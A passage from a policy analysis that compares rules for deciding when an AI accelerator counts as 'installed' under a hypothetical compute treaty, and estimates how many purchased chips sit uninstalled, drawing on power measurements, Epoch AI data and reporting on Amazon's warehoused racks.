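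Counting racks instead of chips would reduce the number of items to about 280,000 if all 20.2 million chips were in racks of 72. Even so, records for so many items will contain mistakes. If the database had the wrong location for one chip in a thousand, more than 20,000 chips would appear to be in the wrong place. One missile outside its declared location was a violation under New START, but a chip outside its declared location might only mean that a technician had scanned the wrong label.

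Current knowledge of where chips are is also poor. The same paper reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the data centers housing only about 15% of the total. That search covered only large facilities and used public sources, so governments could presumably do better. For now, though, it is much easier to find out who bought a chip than where it is, which all three comparisons require.

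Finally, most of these chips belong to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. This concentration could make reporting easier because a few companies could provide most of the data. But Daley points out that governments would make the commitments while companies did much of the work to carry them out, and that each company has its own secrets and incentives.

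A chip's owner and its user are also often different. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. New START required each country to base its arms on its own territory, so there was little doubt about which country's total they counted toward. A chip might belong to an American company, run in Malaysia and do work for a Chinese customer. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Negotiators would have to decide whether such a chip counts toward the ceiling of the owner's, the host's or the customer's country before it mattered whether the chip was installed.

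## What would make an accelerator count as installed?

Whichever country a chip counts toward, a treaty with separate ceilings needs a test for whether the chip is installed. There are four plausible rules:

- Under the power rule, a chip is installed if it draws electricity or, in a broader version, if it is connected to a live supply.
- Under the network rule, it is installed if it is joined to other chips above a set speed or in a group above a set size.
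- Under the server rule, it is installed once someone has mounted it in a working server or rack.
- Under the position rule, it is installed if it occupies a powered slot at a declared site, whether or not anyone has switched it on.

All four give the same result for a chip running in a large data center, but they differ for chips that are boxed, switched off, idle or on a workbench.

### The power rule

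A busy accelerator draws far more electricity than an idle one. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of H100s at a US national laboratory. An idle chip drew 72.5 watts, compared with about 668 in a stress test and 695 while solving large systems of equations. This nine- to tenfold difference would seem to leave plenty of room for a power threshold between idle and busy chips.

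Loading a program narrows the gap. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured four idle Nvidia chips before and after opening a session in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips.

| Chip | Switched on, no program | Program loaded, no work | Rated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 54 W | 80 W | 300 W |
| L40S | 36 W | 103 W | 350 W |
| H100 | 72 W | 122 W | 700 W |
| B200 | 182 W | 234 W | 1,000 W |

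Opening a session raises the chip's clock from its idle speed to its maximum, and the clock stays there so that the chip can respond quickly to the next request. The amount of data in memory makes almost no difference to power draw. An H100 holding a language model drew within 0.03 watts of one holding the same session and a block of empty memory.

Nvidia now offers a setting that turns this behavior off, and Vadari found that it saves nearly all of the extra power. If a treaty counted accelerators drawing more than 100 watts as installed, an H100 with a model loaded and ready would count, because it draws 122 watts. Its owner could have it counted as stored by changing that setting, with the model still in memory.

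A higher power threshold would miss chips that are working. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that an H100 capped at 200 watts can still move data to and from its memory at full speed, and the speed of moving data is the bottleneck in some AI work. A B200 with nothing loaded draws almost 200 watts. Separate thresholds for each chip model would help, but owners could still cap the power to stay below them.

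Telling idle from busy is even harder with a meter on the whole server. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) gives a rough figure of 2 to 3 kilowatts for an idle H100 server, including its CPUs, fans and networking. An earlier study that Vercellino and colleagues cite found that an eight-chip H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts.

A chip's activity also changes too often for anyone to report each change. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power and activity of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. They found about 4.6 million pauses of at least five seconds in which a chip had a program loaded but did almost nothing, or about 196 per chip per day. Half of these pauses lasted nine seconds or less. In a separate test, they left a program loaded but inactive for 2,048 seconds, and the chip's power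 draw stayed high throughout.

Total electricity use is also a poor guide to the number of chips. The university's GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at their rated maximum, so dividing the cluster's consumption by the rated power of one chip would have given about 315 chips instead of 756.

The broader version of the power rule avoids these problems because it depends only on whether the chip has a live supply. But a supply is easy to interrupt. Country A, from the earlier example, could cut its installed total from 216,000 accelerators to 144,000 by opening the circuit breakers on 1,000 racks, then close them after the count.

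### The network rule

Training a large model takes many chips working together, so a connection to other chips might be a better sign of use than electricity, although much of the network comes with the rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a GB300 rack in which each accelerator has 18 ports, one for each of the rack's 18 switch chips. Any accelerator can reach any other in the rack without an outside network.

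So a rack is a small cluster before it joins a large one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the scale above which their draft treaty would ban training. A GB300 rack is equivalent to 182 H100s, so on the same assumptions:

731 days × 16 ÷ 182 ≈ 64 days

A network rule that covered only the links between racks would miss a machine that could reach the banned scale in about nine weeks. If the rule also covered links inside the rack, a crated rack would count as installed because its internal links are already in place. The drafters could count only links that are carrying data, but those need electricity, so this version would have the same problems as the power rule.

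The drafters would have to decide which network between racks an accelerator must be connected to in order to count as installed. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with about 83,000 GB200 accelerators. Each has a connection of 800 gigabits per second to a network for joint work and another of 200 gigabits per second to an ordinary network for general traffic. If Meta unplugged the faster network, it could no longer train very large models there, but each group of 72 chips could presumably still answer users' requests over the slower one.

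An operator can easily separate groups of chips by unplugging cables or reconfiguring switches. The network rule is more useful for deciding which small groups of chips to leave out of the treaty altogether.

### The server rule

The server rule would be easy to administer if chips left the factory loose and a technician mounted each one at the data center. Each chip would then have a recorded installation date that did not depend on what anyone did with the server afterward.

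Most GB300 accelerators, however, arrive in racks already fitted with server trays, switches and power shelves. Under the server rule, a rack's 72 accelerators would therefore be installed before they reached the customer. Epoch AI points out that delivered chips and servers may be in storage, in transit or in the middle of installation. A rack in transit would count the same as one training a model. Country B's 1,000 boxed racks would all count as installed too, and the lower ceiling would cover nearly everything the country owned, much as it would under the bomber rule.

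An owner could exploit the word "working" by taking the power shelves out of a boxed rack, putting them on the next pallet and declaring the rack incomplete. The treaty would then need to list the parts of a complete rack, but companies build racks differently. Meta splits 72 GB200 accelerators between two racks of 36 and connects the racks' switches with cables. Because the building has no liquid cooling of its own, Meta also pairs each of those racks with two more that contain cooling equipment, so one working unit fills six cabinets. If the two cabinets of accelerators arrive a month before the other four, it isn't obvious whether they are a working rack.

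### The position rule

The position rule applies New START's containment test to chips, so a chip counts as installed when it is in a powered slot. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a US fact sheet on the treaty, argues that this test is closer to the ordinary meaning of "deployed" than START I's rule was. To apply the rule to a chip, someone has to establish that it is in the slot and that the slot can run it.

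The *START Treaty Definitions Annex* presumed that deployed launchers were loaded. A chip treaty could similarly assume that every powered slot holds a chip, so nobody would have to open a rack to count them.

Epoch AI already estimates chip numbers in a similar way when it has no direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it works out a site's power capacity from the number and size of the cooling units outside, then divides by the power each chip and its supporting equipment would need. For a site with 100 megawatts available for computing equipment and filled with GB300s:

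100,000,000 W ÷ (1,944 W × 1.14) ≈ 45,000 accelerators

Inferring the number of installed accelerators from a hall's power supply works well for estimates but less well as a legal definition. A half-empty hall would count as full, just as empty silos did under START I. The method can also undercount. Ardestani and colleagues found that Meta would get the most computing from a fixed power supply by limiting each accelerator to 80% of its maximum power and installing more of them. An estimate that assumed full power would then be too low. Counting the chips in slots avoids both errors.

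The position rule needs a careful definition of "powered," because data centers have some slack in their electrical limits. For this cluster, Meta raised its planned computing load per main switchboard from 2.5 to 2.7 megawatts. It also lets the ratings of the panels below a switchboard add up to more than the switchboard can supply. An owner could therefore have 1,000 racks in place with enough power to run only 900 at full speed, and claim that the other 100 were stored. A better definition would consider each slot separately and count it as powered if it could run its chip while others were off.

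A slot might also supply less power than the chip is rated for. In Meta's tests, a GB200 kept its full memory speed when its power limit fell from 1,200 watts to 1,000, and lost 15% of it at 800. Calculation speed fell too, by an amount that depended on the workload. This will matter more as racks are designed for higher power. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses a design figure of 220 kilowatts for a rack of Rubin accelerators. A rack of GB300s, the previous generation, is designed for 135 kilowatts. A Rubin rack in a position built for a GB300 rack might still run at reduced power, but its owner could call it stored if "powered" meant full rated power.

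Finally, a slot should still count as powered after someone opens a breaker. An empty silo still counted under New START, and a slot could likewise count as powered from the day its supply first went live until the owner physically removed the equipment that feeds it.

To reduce its installed total under this rule, Country A would have to take chips out of their slots. Emptying 1,000 racks would require removing 18,000 server trays of 29 kilograms each, or disconnecting whole racks from power and cooling and wheeling them away. Technicians routinely remove individual trays, so a company could do this, but it would take labor and storage space, and the chips would have physically moved.

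An easier way to evade the rule is to run chips at an undeclared site. Taken literally, the position rule would not count those chips as installed, even while they were running.

### Seven cases

The table applies the four rules to seven cases. It uses the broader version of the power rule, under which a live connection is enough. For the network rule, chips count as joined if cables faster than 25 gigabits per second connect a group equivalent to more than 16 H100s, whether or not the links are active. Both thresholds come from Scher and colleagues. For the server rule, a server that is temporarily off still counts as working.

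| Case | Power rule | Network rule | Server rule | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished GB300 rack in a warehouse | Stored | Installed | Installed | Stored |
| Rack bolted down with no power | Stored | Installed | Installed | Stored if the supply has never been live; installed if it is only switched off |
| Hot spare (powered and connected, with no work assigned) | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed |
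| Server switched off for maintenance but still in its rack | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed |
| Chip on a test bench | Installed during the test | Not installed | Installed only if the bench uses a working server | Not installed |
| Powered server with eight H100s, in an office | Installed | Not installed | Installed | Not installed unless the office is a declared site |
| Loose module at a repair firm | Not installed | Not installed | Not installed | Not installed |

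The rules agree that a hot spare is installed, though its owner may think of it as part of the spare pool. A hot spare could take on work at once, and from outside it looks like any other idle chip. Vadari's data include 18 days of readings from 14 H100s in service, whose average utilization was 0.11%. A definition based on activity would have treated almost all of those chips as unused, even though they had been bought, mounted and powered. It makes more sense to count hot spares as installed and reserve the spare pool for chips outside their slots.

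The rules agree on the maintenance case only because of the assumptions behind the table. If a chip had to draw electricity to count under the power rule, the server would leave the installed total whenever a technician switched it off and return when the technician switched it back on. If the technician took the tray out to a workshop, it would leave the installed total under the position rule too. The owner would have a change to report each time, as with a missile lifted out of its silo.

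The most important disagreement between the rules is over the warehouse rack, since a reserve for breakout would probably consist of racks like it. The network and server rules count the whole reserve as installed. That would be safe for the other side, but the treaty would have no separate category for complete racks in storage. The power and position rules count the rack as stored, as two separate ceilings require.

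A rack that is bolted down but has no power is harder to classify. If the utility has not yet connected a new hall, the racks in it can't run, and counting them as installed would penalize the owner for taking delivery early. If the hall is connected and only its main breaker is open, the racks could start within hours. An inspector would see the same dark racks in both cases. The position rule distinguishes them by the history of each hall's power supply, so someone has to record when each hall first received power.

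A chip on a test bench could be exempt from counting as installed, just as a missile in a test launcher is exempt from counting as deployed under New START, provided the bench is declared and can't hold many chips. A cap on the number of benches, like New START's cap on test bombers, would prevent an owner from fitting out a hall with 1,000 of them to avoid the count.

Eight H100s in an office are running, but they are too few to matter much. Eight B300s, the accelerators in a GB300 rack, are equivalent to about 20 H100s, which would put the same office above the threshold of 16 H100 equivalents. The exemption therefore has to depend on computing power, because the same number of chips or servers provides a different amount of it with every new model.

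The loose module is the easiest case because it can't run without a server. But if the repair firm has a test server on site, plugging the module into it would make the module count as installed under the server rule and, while the server is on, under the power rule too.

### How existing definitions draw the line

Scher and colleagues define a *covered chip cluster* as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. A networked cluster has to meet only one of three conditions:

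- the chips are physically in the same place
- the total bandwidth between separate servers is more than 25 gigabits per second
- the chips are networked to perform work together

Examples include a GB200 rack and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. The figure of 25 gigabits per second was chosen because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Links inside a GB300 rack run at more than 500 times that speed.

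The first condition makes the definition much wider than a network rule. It would cover the three H100 servers even if they were unplugged in a storeroom, because they are together and equivalent to 24 H100s. It would also cover a finished rack in a warehouse. A repair firm would be covered once it held three loose GB300 modules. Their six accelerators are equivalent to only 15 H100s in speed, but they have about 1,700 gigabytes of memory, which is over the limit of 1,280.

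Scher and colleagues also treat broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. They would bar owners from splitting up a cluster to escape the definition or rotating small groups of chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

This broad definition suits their purpose of finding and monitoring chips. They want inspectors to be able to confirm that chips are switched off where using them would be unsafe, but switching a chip off doesn't change its legal category. A treaty with two ceilings couldn't define "installed" as being in a covered chip cluster, because nearly every chip worth limiting would qualify. It could use the cluster definition to decide which chips the treaty applies to, then sort those chips by position.

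Epoch AI's definitions come closer to a test of position. Its estimates of the computing power that AI developers use include chips that are available for operation, even if they are sometimes idle. In its model of Meta, the "operational share" is the fraction of owned chips that are up and running. Its database of data centers records, by date, the number of operational buildings, the power capacity for computing equipment and the number of chips deployed, none of which depends on how busy the chips are.

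Deciding when a building is operational takes some guesswork. Epoch AI's sample entry for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, dated March 2026, lists two operational buildings with 206 megawatts for computing equipment. Two more looked complete, but Epoch AI thought they might still be starting up, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them. If the buildings are alike, counting the other two would have doubled the site's total. At another site, Epoch AI estimated that a building was operational because little construction remained. Epoch AI also uses drone video and thermal images to estimate when sites start running. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) lists the first sign of live electrical load among its milestones.

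These methods are reasonable for research, where assigning a building to the wrong month does little harm. Under a treaty, the same mistake could lead one party to accuse another of having tens of thousands of undeclared chips.

A treaty would also need a narrower definition of a site than Epoch AI's. *Data Centers* treats nearby buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 kilometers apart, even if no network connects them. A warehouse could easily be that close to the hall it supplies. If a treaty counted every chip at such a declared site as installed, it would include the chips stored in the warehouse, so the test has to apply to the slot rather than the site.

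Company figures usually describe capacity, and their definitions can be unclear. SpaceX reported a "nameplate" capacity of 1.0 gigawatts for its AI data centers at the end of March 2026, which suggests a rating rather than a measurement. OpenAI put its computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this most likely means power for computing equipment alone, but gives a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other overheads, in which case the computing equipment would account for only about 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts.

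Documents filed with regulators are more precise, but they often describe plans. Air permits in the United States list a data center's backup generators and their power because the generators pollute when they run. These permits don't show whether any chips have been installed, and Epoch AI, which uses them to estimate capacity, warns that the plans in them can go out of date.

### Position first, electricity as a backstop

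The position rule holds up best, but it needs help from the power rule for chips outside declared slots. A workable definition might be:

*An accelerator is installed if it is in a slot that can run it, or if it is connected to a live supply anywhere else, except on a declared test bench. Switching off the chip or its slot does not change its status.*

Under this definition, powering a chip can make it count as installed, but cutting its power can't remove it from the total. A rack running in an undeclared building would count as installed, and failing to declare the building would be a separate violation. The definition would apply only to groups of chips above a size threshold, and the covered chip cluster is a reasonable starting point for setting it. With that threshold, the treaty would not cover eight H100s in an office but would count eight B300s there as installed.

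Country A could no longer comply by opening breakers. Country B's boxed racks would count as stored until it put them into powered slots. The server rule would not determine status, although racks and trays might still be convenient units for record-keeping.

The definition counts racks in unconnected halls as stored, even when they need only electricity to run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that very large data centers come online in stages, so accelerators would move from stored to installed in large batches. One building like those in the Abilene entry has about 103 megawatts for computing equipment, enough for about 46,000 GB300 accelerators. If the racks were already in place, all of these accelerators would become installed on the day the building first received power, and the owner's country would need room for them under its lower ceiling beforehand.

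## How many accelerators have been bought but not installed?

Some racks are already idle because the buildings meant for them don't have power yet. Nobody publishes a count of these racks, so estimates have to start from sales. Epoch AI's figures suggest that between a fifth and two-fifths of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. Most of those chips were probably on their way to being installed, but by late 2026 at least one of the largest buyers was receiving racks it had no electricity to run.

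### From scarce chips to scarce power

In 2024 the main difficulty was getting chips. Buyers ordered far ahead, and by August Google had ordered 400,000 GB200 accelerators, worth roughly $15 billion, according to Epoch AI. Production was still a constraint in 2025, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes to shortages of fast memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. When chips are the scarcest part of a data center, a buyer has a strong reason to install them as soon as they arrive.

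Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because it lacked "warm shells," meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. *What if we run out of capacity*, which collects executives' remarks on the subject, dates the remark to October 2025. Nadella said only that this "may" be happening and gave no number, although the remark is often quoted as an admission.

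The two shortages overlapped for a while. *Beyond GPUs, AI Companies Are Racing for Power-On Dates* (2026) notes that TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and others, still described supply as tight in the first quarter of 2026. By October, analysts at Morgan Stanley were writing that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them." Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, quotes them and reports that they expect US data center developers to fall about a third short of the electricity needed to run the chips sold through 2028.

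Electricity is only one cause of data center delays. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough power for its data centers but struggles to get it to the right places. Bryant also cites shortages of equipment and labor, slow permits and local opposition. Half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October.

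### Amazon's early racks

The most detailed evidence of chips in warehouses comes from internal Amazon emails written in August 2026, which Business Insider described that October. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks at US facilities in August, before their final deployment. One email projected another $3 billion a month "for the foreseeable future" (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*). Some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but not the power to turn them on, so the racks went to intermediate warehouses.

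A rack price turns these sums into chips. The technology writer Ed Zitron uses $3 million for a rack of 72 GB200s. Google's order of 2024 implies a similar figure, since $15 billion divided by 400,000 chips is $37,500 each, or $2.7 million for 72. At $3 million:

$5 billion ÷ $3 million ≈ 1,670 racks ≈ 120,000 accelerators

$3 billion ÷ $3 million = 1,000 racks = 72,000 accelerators a month

That is about 300,000 H100-equivalents in August and 182,000 in each later month. A GB300 rack probably costs more than its predecessor, and at $4 million per rack the counts would be a quarter lower. As a loose check, TweakTown's *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026) reports that in August Amazon added two million chips to its Nvidia orders, with deliveries through 2028. Spread evenly over the 29 months from August 2026, that is about 69,000 chips a month.

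So Amazon expected to receive as many racks each month as Country B kept in boxes in the earlier example, and would need about another 220 megawatts each month to run them.

These are deliveries, not a stock of idle racks. The number in warehouses depends on how long each rack stays there. If every rack waited one month, Amazon would have about 1,000 in storage at any time; if every rack waited six months, it would have about 6,000. The published accounts don't give the waiting time or the share of racks that went to a warehouse.

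Amazon said it regularly stages finished hardware near its sites and called this "best business practice," according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). One email contained a complaint that a team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting the racks into data centers. *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this was true of the company as a whole. The complaint and the denial could both be true, since one team can lack a plan that the company has.

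Taking delivery early also changes who owns a waiting rack. Amazon used to pay only after the equipment was in the data center, so suppliers had to finance it until then, according to Long Yue's (龙) Chinese-language article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*. Now Amazon pays first, partly to stop competitors from getting the hardware. Some of the racks in its warehouses would otherwise have been waiting at a supplier's. The number of stored chips that Amazon owns would therefore jump, while the world's total might hardly change.

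### Sold and operating

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has no direct count of how many were running, so it assumes that chips start work one quarter after they are sold. On that assumption, the roughly 16 million sold by the end of September were running by the end of December, and about 4 million were not yet installed. If the delay were two quarters, about 12 million would have been running and about 8 million not yet installed.

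The estimate of the delay is based largely on figures from one company. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months after delivery to start earning money. By late 2025, it said this took weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company receives the hardware, so the time from sale to use can be longer than CoreWeave's figure. One quarter is a reasonable middle assumption, though a company with power problems could take much longer.

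A general rule follows from the same reasoning. Suppose that the stock of chips sold doubles every T months and that each chip takes L months to install. The chips running today are those that had been sold L months ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of 2^(−L/T). So:

uninstalled share = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total stock will eventually double that fast too. The table compares this nine-month doubling time with one of 24 months.

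| Installation time | Uninstalled share, doubling every 9 months | Uninstalled share, doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 3% |
| 3 months | 21% | 8% |
| 6 months | 37% | 16% |
| 12 months | 60% | 29% |

In 2025 the stock grew faster than this: it tripled, doubling about every 7.6 months. The rule then gives 24% for a three-month delay and 42% for a six-month delay, close to Epoch AI's rounded figures of 20% and 40%.

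The rule shows that growth alone can leave a large share of chips uninstalled. If the industry takes three months to install a chip and its stock doubles every nine months, a fifth of all chips will be waiting even if no installation is late. The share would shrink if growth slowed. If a treaty froze national stocks, the chips in transit would all be installed within one installation period, provided there were slots for them. Normal installation time would not explain any chips still in storage after that.

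If the nine-month doubling continued after the end of 2025, the total would reach about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. About 8 million of these would be uninstalled with a three-month delay, and 15 million with a six-month delay. The racks that Amazon expected in August and September, about 485,000 H100-equivalents, would be only around 6% of the 8 million even if none of them had been plugged in.

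News reports can blur the distinction between sold and running chips. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 New York Times article that cites Epoch AI for a figure of about 20 million AI chips "crammed into the data centers." That figure is in chips, not H100-equivalents, and is similar to the world total in *How to Catch a GPU*. If it comes from Epoch AI's sales estimates, which include chips not yet online, some of the 20 million had not yet been installed.

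The sales figures also leave out unsold chips. Epoch AI uses the inventories on Nvidia's and AMD's balance sheets to account for chips that the companies have made but not yet recorded as sold. Under a treaty, these would also count as stored accelerators, owned by the chip designer.

### Are far more chips idle?

Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks the backlog is much larger than installation times suggest. In March 2026 Zitron, in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, estimated how much Nvidia hardware the United States had bought in the previous year and subtracted what new data centers could hold:

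1. Nvidia's data center revenue for the year to January 2026 was $195.7 billion. About 69% of Nvidia's revenue comes from the United States, so American buyers spent about $135 billion.
2. About 3 gigawatts of new computing capacity started running in North America in 2025.
3. At $30 million of chips and related hardware per megawatt, 3 gigawatts holds $90 billion worth.
4. That leaves roughly $44 billion uninstalled.

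The price per megawatt looks about right. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of that is for computing equipment, which comes to roughly $27 million per megawatt.

The weak point is the 3 gigawatts. Zitron derived it from property firms' reports that define new capacity in different ways. One built on the firm CBRE's data gives 2.7 gigawatts, while Cushman & Wakefield estimated about 4 gigawatts and Avison Young's quarterly figures add up to 5.4. The last two cover only buildings meant for rent, and they may include halls that are finished but empty. The answer changes completely depending on which number goes into the sum:

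| New capacity in 2025 | Hardware it could hold | Left over from $135 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 GW | $81 billion | $54 billion |
| 3 GW | $90 billion | $45 billion |
| 4 GW | $120 billion | $15 billion |
| 5.4 GW | $163 billion | Nothing |

American companies also install some of their chips abroad, which would lower the remainder, but Google's and Amazon's own chips fill part of the new capacity, which would raise it. The calculation gives only one year's addition to the backlog and omits chips that were already waiting when the year began.

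Even so, Zitron's result is closer to Epoch AI's than the article's tone suggests. The remaining $44 billion equals about four months of American purchases at that year's average rate, or less at the higher rate of the final months.

In September, Zitron (2026) went further, arguing in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that most of the GPUs in the current buildout are in inventory and that buyers take years to install them. Under the lag rule, with the stock doubling every nine months, more than half of all chips would be uninstalled only if the typical delay exceeded nine months, which is three times the delay CoreWeave reported in its slower period.

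Microsoft is the main example. Working with the Guardian, Zitron found that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips. He later added that the chips in operation were worth around $50 billion and had about 2 gigawatts of capacity. Bloomberg separately reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were for AI chips. The other 10 gigawatts are not evidence of idle accelerators, because Microsoft runs a lot of ordinary cloud computing.

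The $50 billion is more informative. Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 to Microsoft, or roughly $41 billion. Microsoft also bought chips before and after 2025, so it has probably paid for much more than it was running. But most of its chips would be idle only if it had bought more than $100 billion worth. Heavy buying in 2026 could have brought its purchases near that level, but Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment as well as chips. Zitron also couldn't establish whether the 2.2 million included chips set aside for OpenAI.

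One of Zitron's own examples suggests that deliveries sometimes keep pace with construction. OpenAI's Abilene site was planned with 50,000 GPUs per building. In December 2025 Oracle, which supplies OpenAI's computing there, said it had delivered 96,000 GPUs. Two buildings, with planned room for 100,000, were finished at about that time. The site was late, but there is no sign that chips for the unfinished buildings were piling up there.

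A larger number comes from company accounts. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, Bu Shuqing's (卜) Chinese-language summary of Bryant's column, puts the assets that AI companies own but have not yet put into service at nearly $350 billion. Companies usually record such assets as construction in progress, which can include land, half-built data halls and power equipment as well as servers, so the figure is not a measure of stored chips.

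Applying Van Nieuwerburgh's two-thirds share for computing equipment gives a generous estimate:

$350 billion × 2/3 ≈ $233 billion

$233 billion ÷ $3 million ≈ 78,000 racks ≈ 14 million H100-equivalents

That is close to the 15 million that a six-month delay implies for September 2026. The true figure for these companies is probably much lower, because the equipment goes in last. Bryant reports that Amazon typically buys servers only "a few months" before a data center opens, so an unfinished site is mostly building work. Accounts of this kind are also in dollars rather than chips, and they can include racks still in boxes under the same heading as building work.

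### What is known about China

There is less evidence on China. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales there from the revenue on chips made for the Chinese market, such as the H20, and assumes that all of Huawei's AI chips go to Chinese customers. It does not explicitly model chips smuggled into the country. Smuggled chips presumably still appear in the world total, but under other buyers, and it is unknown whether they are running.

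Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, disclosed how many units it produced and how many it sold in its annual report for 2025, according to Epoch AI. The difference is the number of units added to its unsold stock that year, which would be useful to know for every manufacturer. But the figures cover all of Cambricon's products and don't show what customers did with the chips.

Accelerators in an idle Chinese data center would not count as stored if they were in powered slots. Such underuse is common among ordinary companies elsewhere. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) describes surveys that the technology outlet VentureBeat ran from July to September 2026, with 385 respondents from organizations of at least 100 people. About 79% said their GPUs were idle at least half the time. Many had bought early because they feared a shortage. Reports of empty halls are a separate matter, because a hall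 without chips is space where a country could install more.

### Transit, waiting and stockpiling

Uninstalled chips fall into three groups. Some are in normal transit, which includes shipping, assembly and testing. Others have reached their owner and are waiting for a building or for power. A third group would be chips bought to be stockpiled.

Transit is the easiest to estimate, because the lag rule gives a baseline. If accelerators normally take three months to go from sale to use, about a fifth of the stock is in transit while growth stays at its recent pace. Any uninstalled accelerators beyond that share are delayed or stockpiled. But the baseline depends on the assumed time. If the normal time is two months, about 14% of the stock is in transit, a difference of more than 2 million H100-equivalents in September 2026.

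Some accelerators clearly wait for power at Amazon, and probably at Microsoft. The number waiting worldwide could be in the hundreds of thousands or the millions, depending on how long the racks wait. A delayed construction site doesn't necessarily leave chips in storage, since the buyer may postpone delivery or send the racks to another site. How quickly the waiting racks could start work and how many installed chips are idle because of faults are separate questions.

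Companies have a strong financial reason not to stockpile. In October 2026 the spot price for renting a B200 was about $6.01 an hour, some 40% above its low in January, according to Long. At that price, 72 of them rented around the clock would earn:

72 × $6.01 × 730 hours ≈ $316,000 a month

The owner of a $3 million rack in a warehouse therefore loses rent worth about a tenth of the purchase price every month, and the rack loses value as newer models come out. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AWS's infrastructure, told colleagues that Amazon does better by spending its capital as late as possible. Rents may not stay this high. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and in a weak market some servers would sit idle because nobody wanted them.

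Fear of shortage gives buyers a reason to acquire accelerators before they can use them. Amazon took its racks early partly because it might otherwise have lost them to a competitor. Those racks are both waiting for power and held in reserve, so the owner's motive won't always determine which group a chip belongs in.

The power shortage could also create a stock of older chips. Bryant reports that the research firm BloombergNEF suggested companies remove old accelerators from existing data centers to make room for more efficient ones. A company that did this and kept the old chips would increase both its stored chips and its installed computing power, but sales figures would show only the new purchases.

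None of this evidence points to a company or government buying accelerators to keep them out of use. But sales figures would not reveal a modest reserve. Country B's 1,000 boxed racks would cost about $3 billion and make up less than half a percent of the world's stock in September 2026. Epoch AI's one-quarter and two-quarter assumptions differed by 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 22,000 such racks.

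## How often do accelerators fail, and how many spares does a cluster need?

To tell spare parts from a stockpile, inspectors would need to know how many spares a cluster requires. That depends on how often accelerators fail, how long repairs take and how many accelerators each repair takes out of service. Assuming a fairly pessimistic failure rate and month-long repairs, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about 800 spares, or 0.8% of its total. If technicians swap four-chip trays instead of single chips, the share rises to about 3%.

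### Interruptions, resets and replacements

Most published failure figures count interruptions to training rather than broken chips. In a typical large training run, thousands of accelerators work in step, so when one stops they all stop. The operators then restart the job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's progress. A software bug or a bad cable may cause an interruption even when every accelerator works.

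Even a fault in an accelerator often requires no new hardware. Nvidia's driver reports each error with a numeric code that points to a remedy. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training cluster by the Korean software company Lablup, lists remedies for several common errors. Restarting the program is enough for a memory error that the chip has contained. A failed NVLink connection calls for a reset of the chip, and a chip that has dropped off its server's internal connection calls for a reboot.

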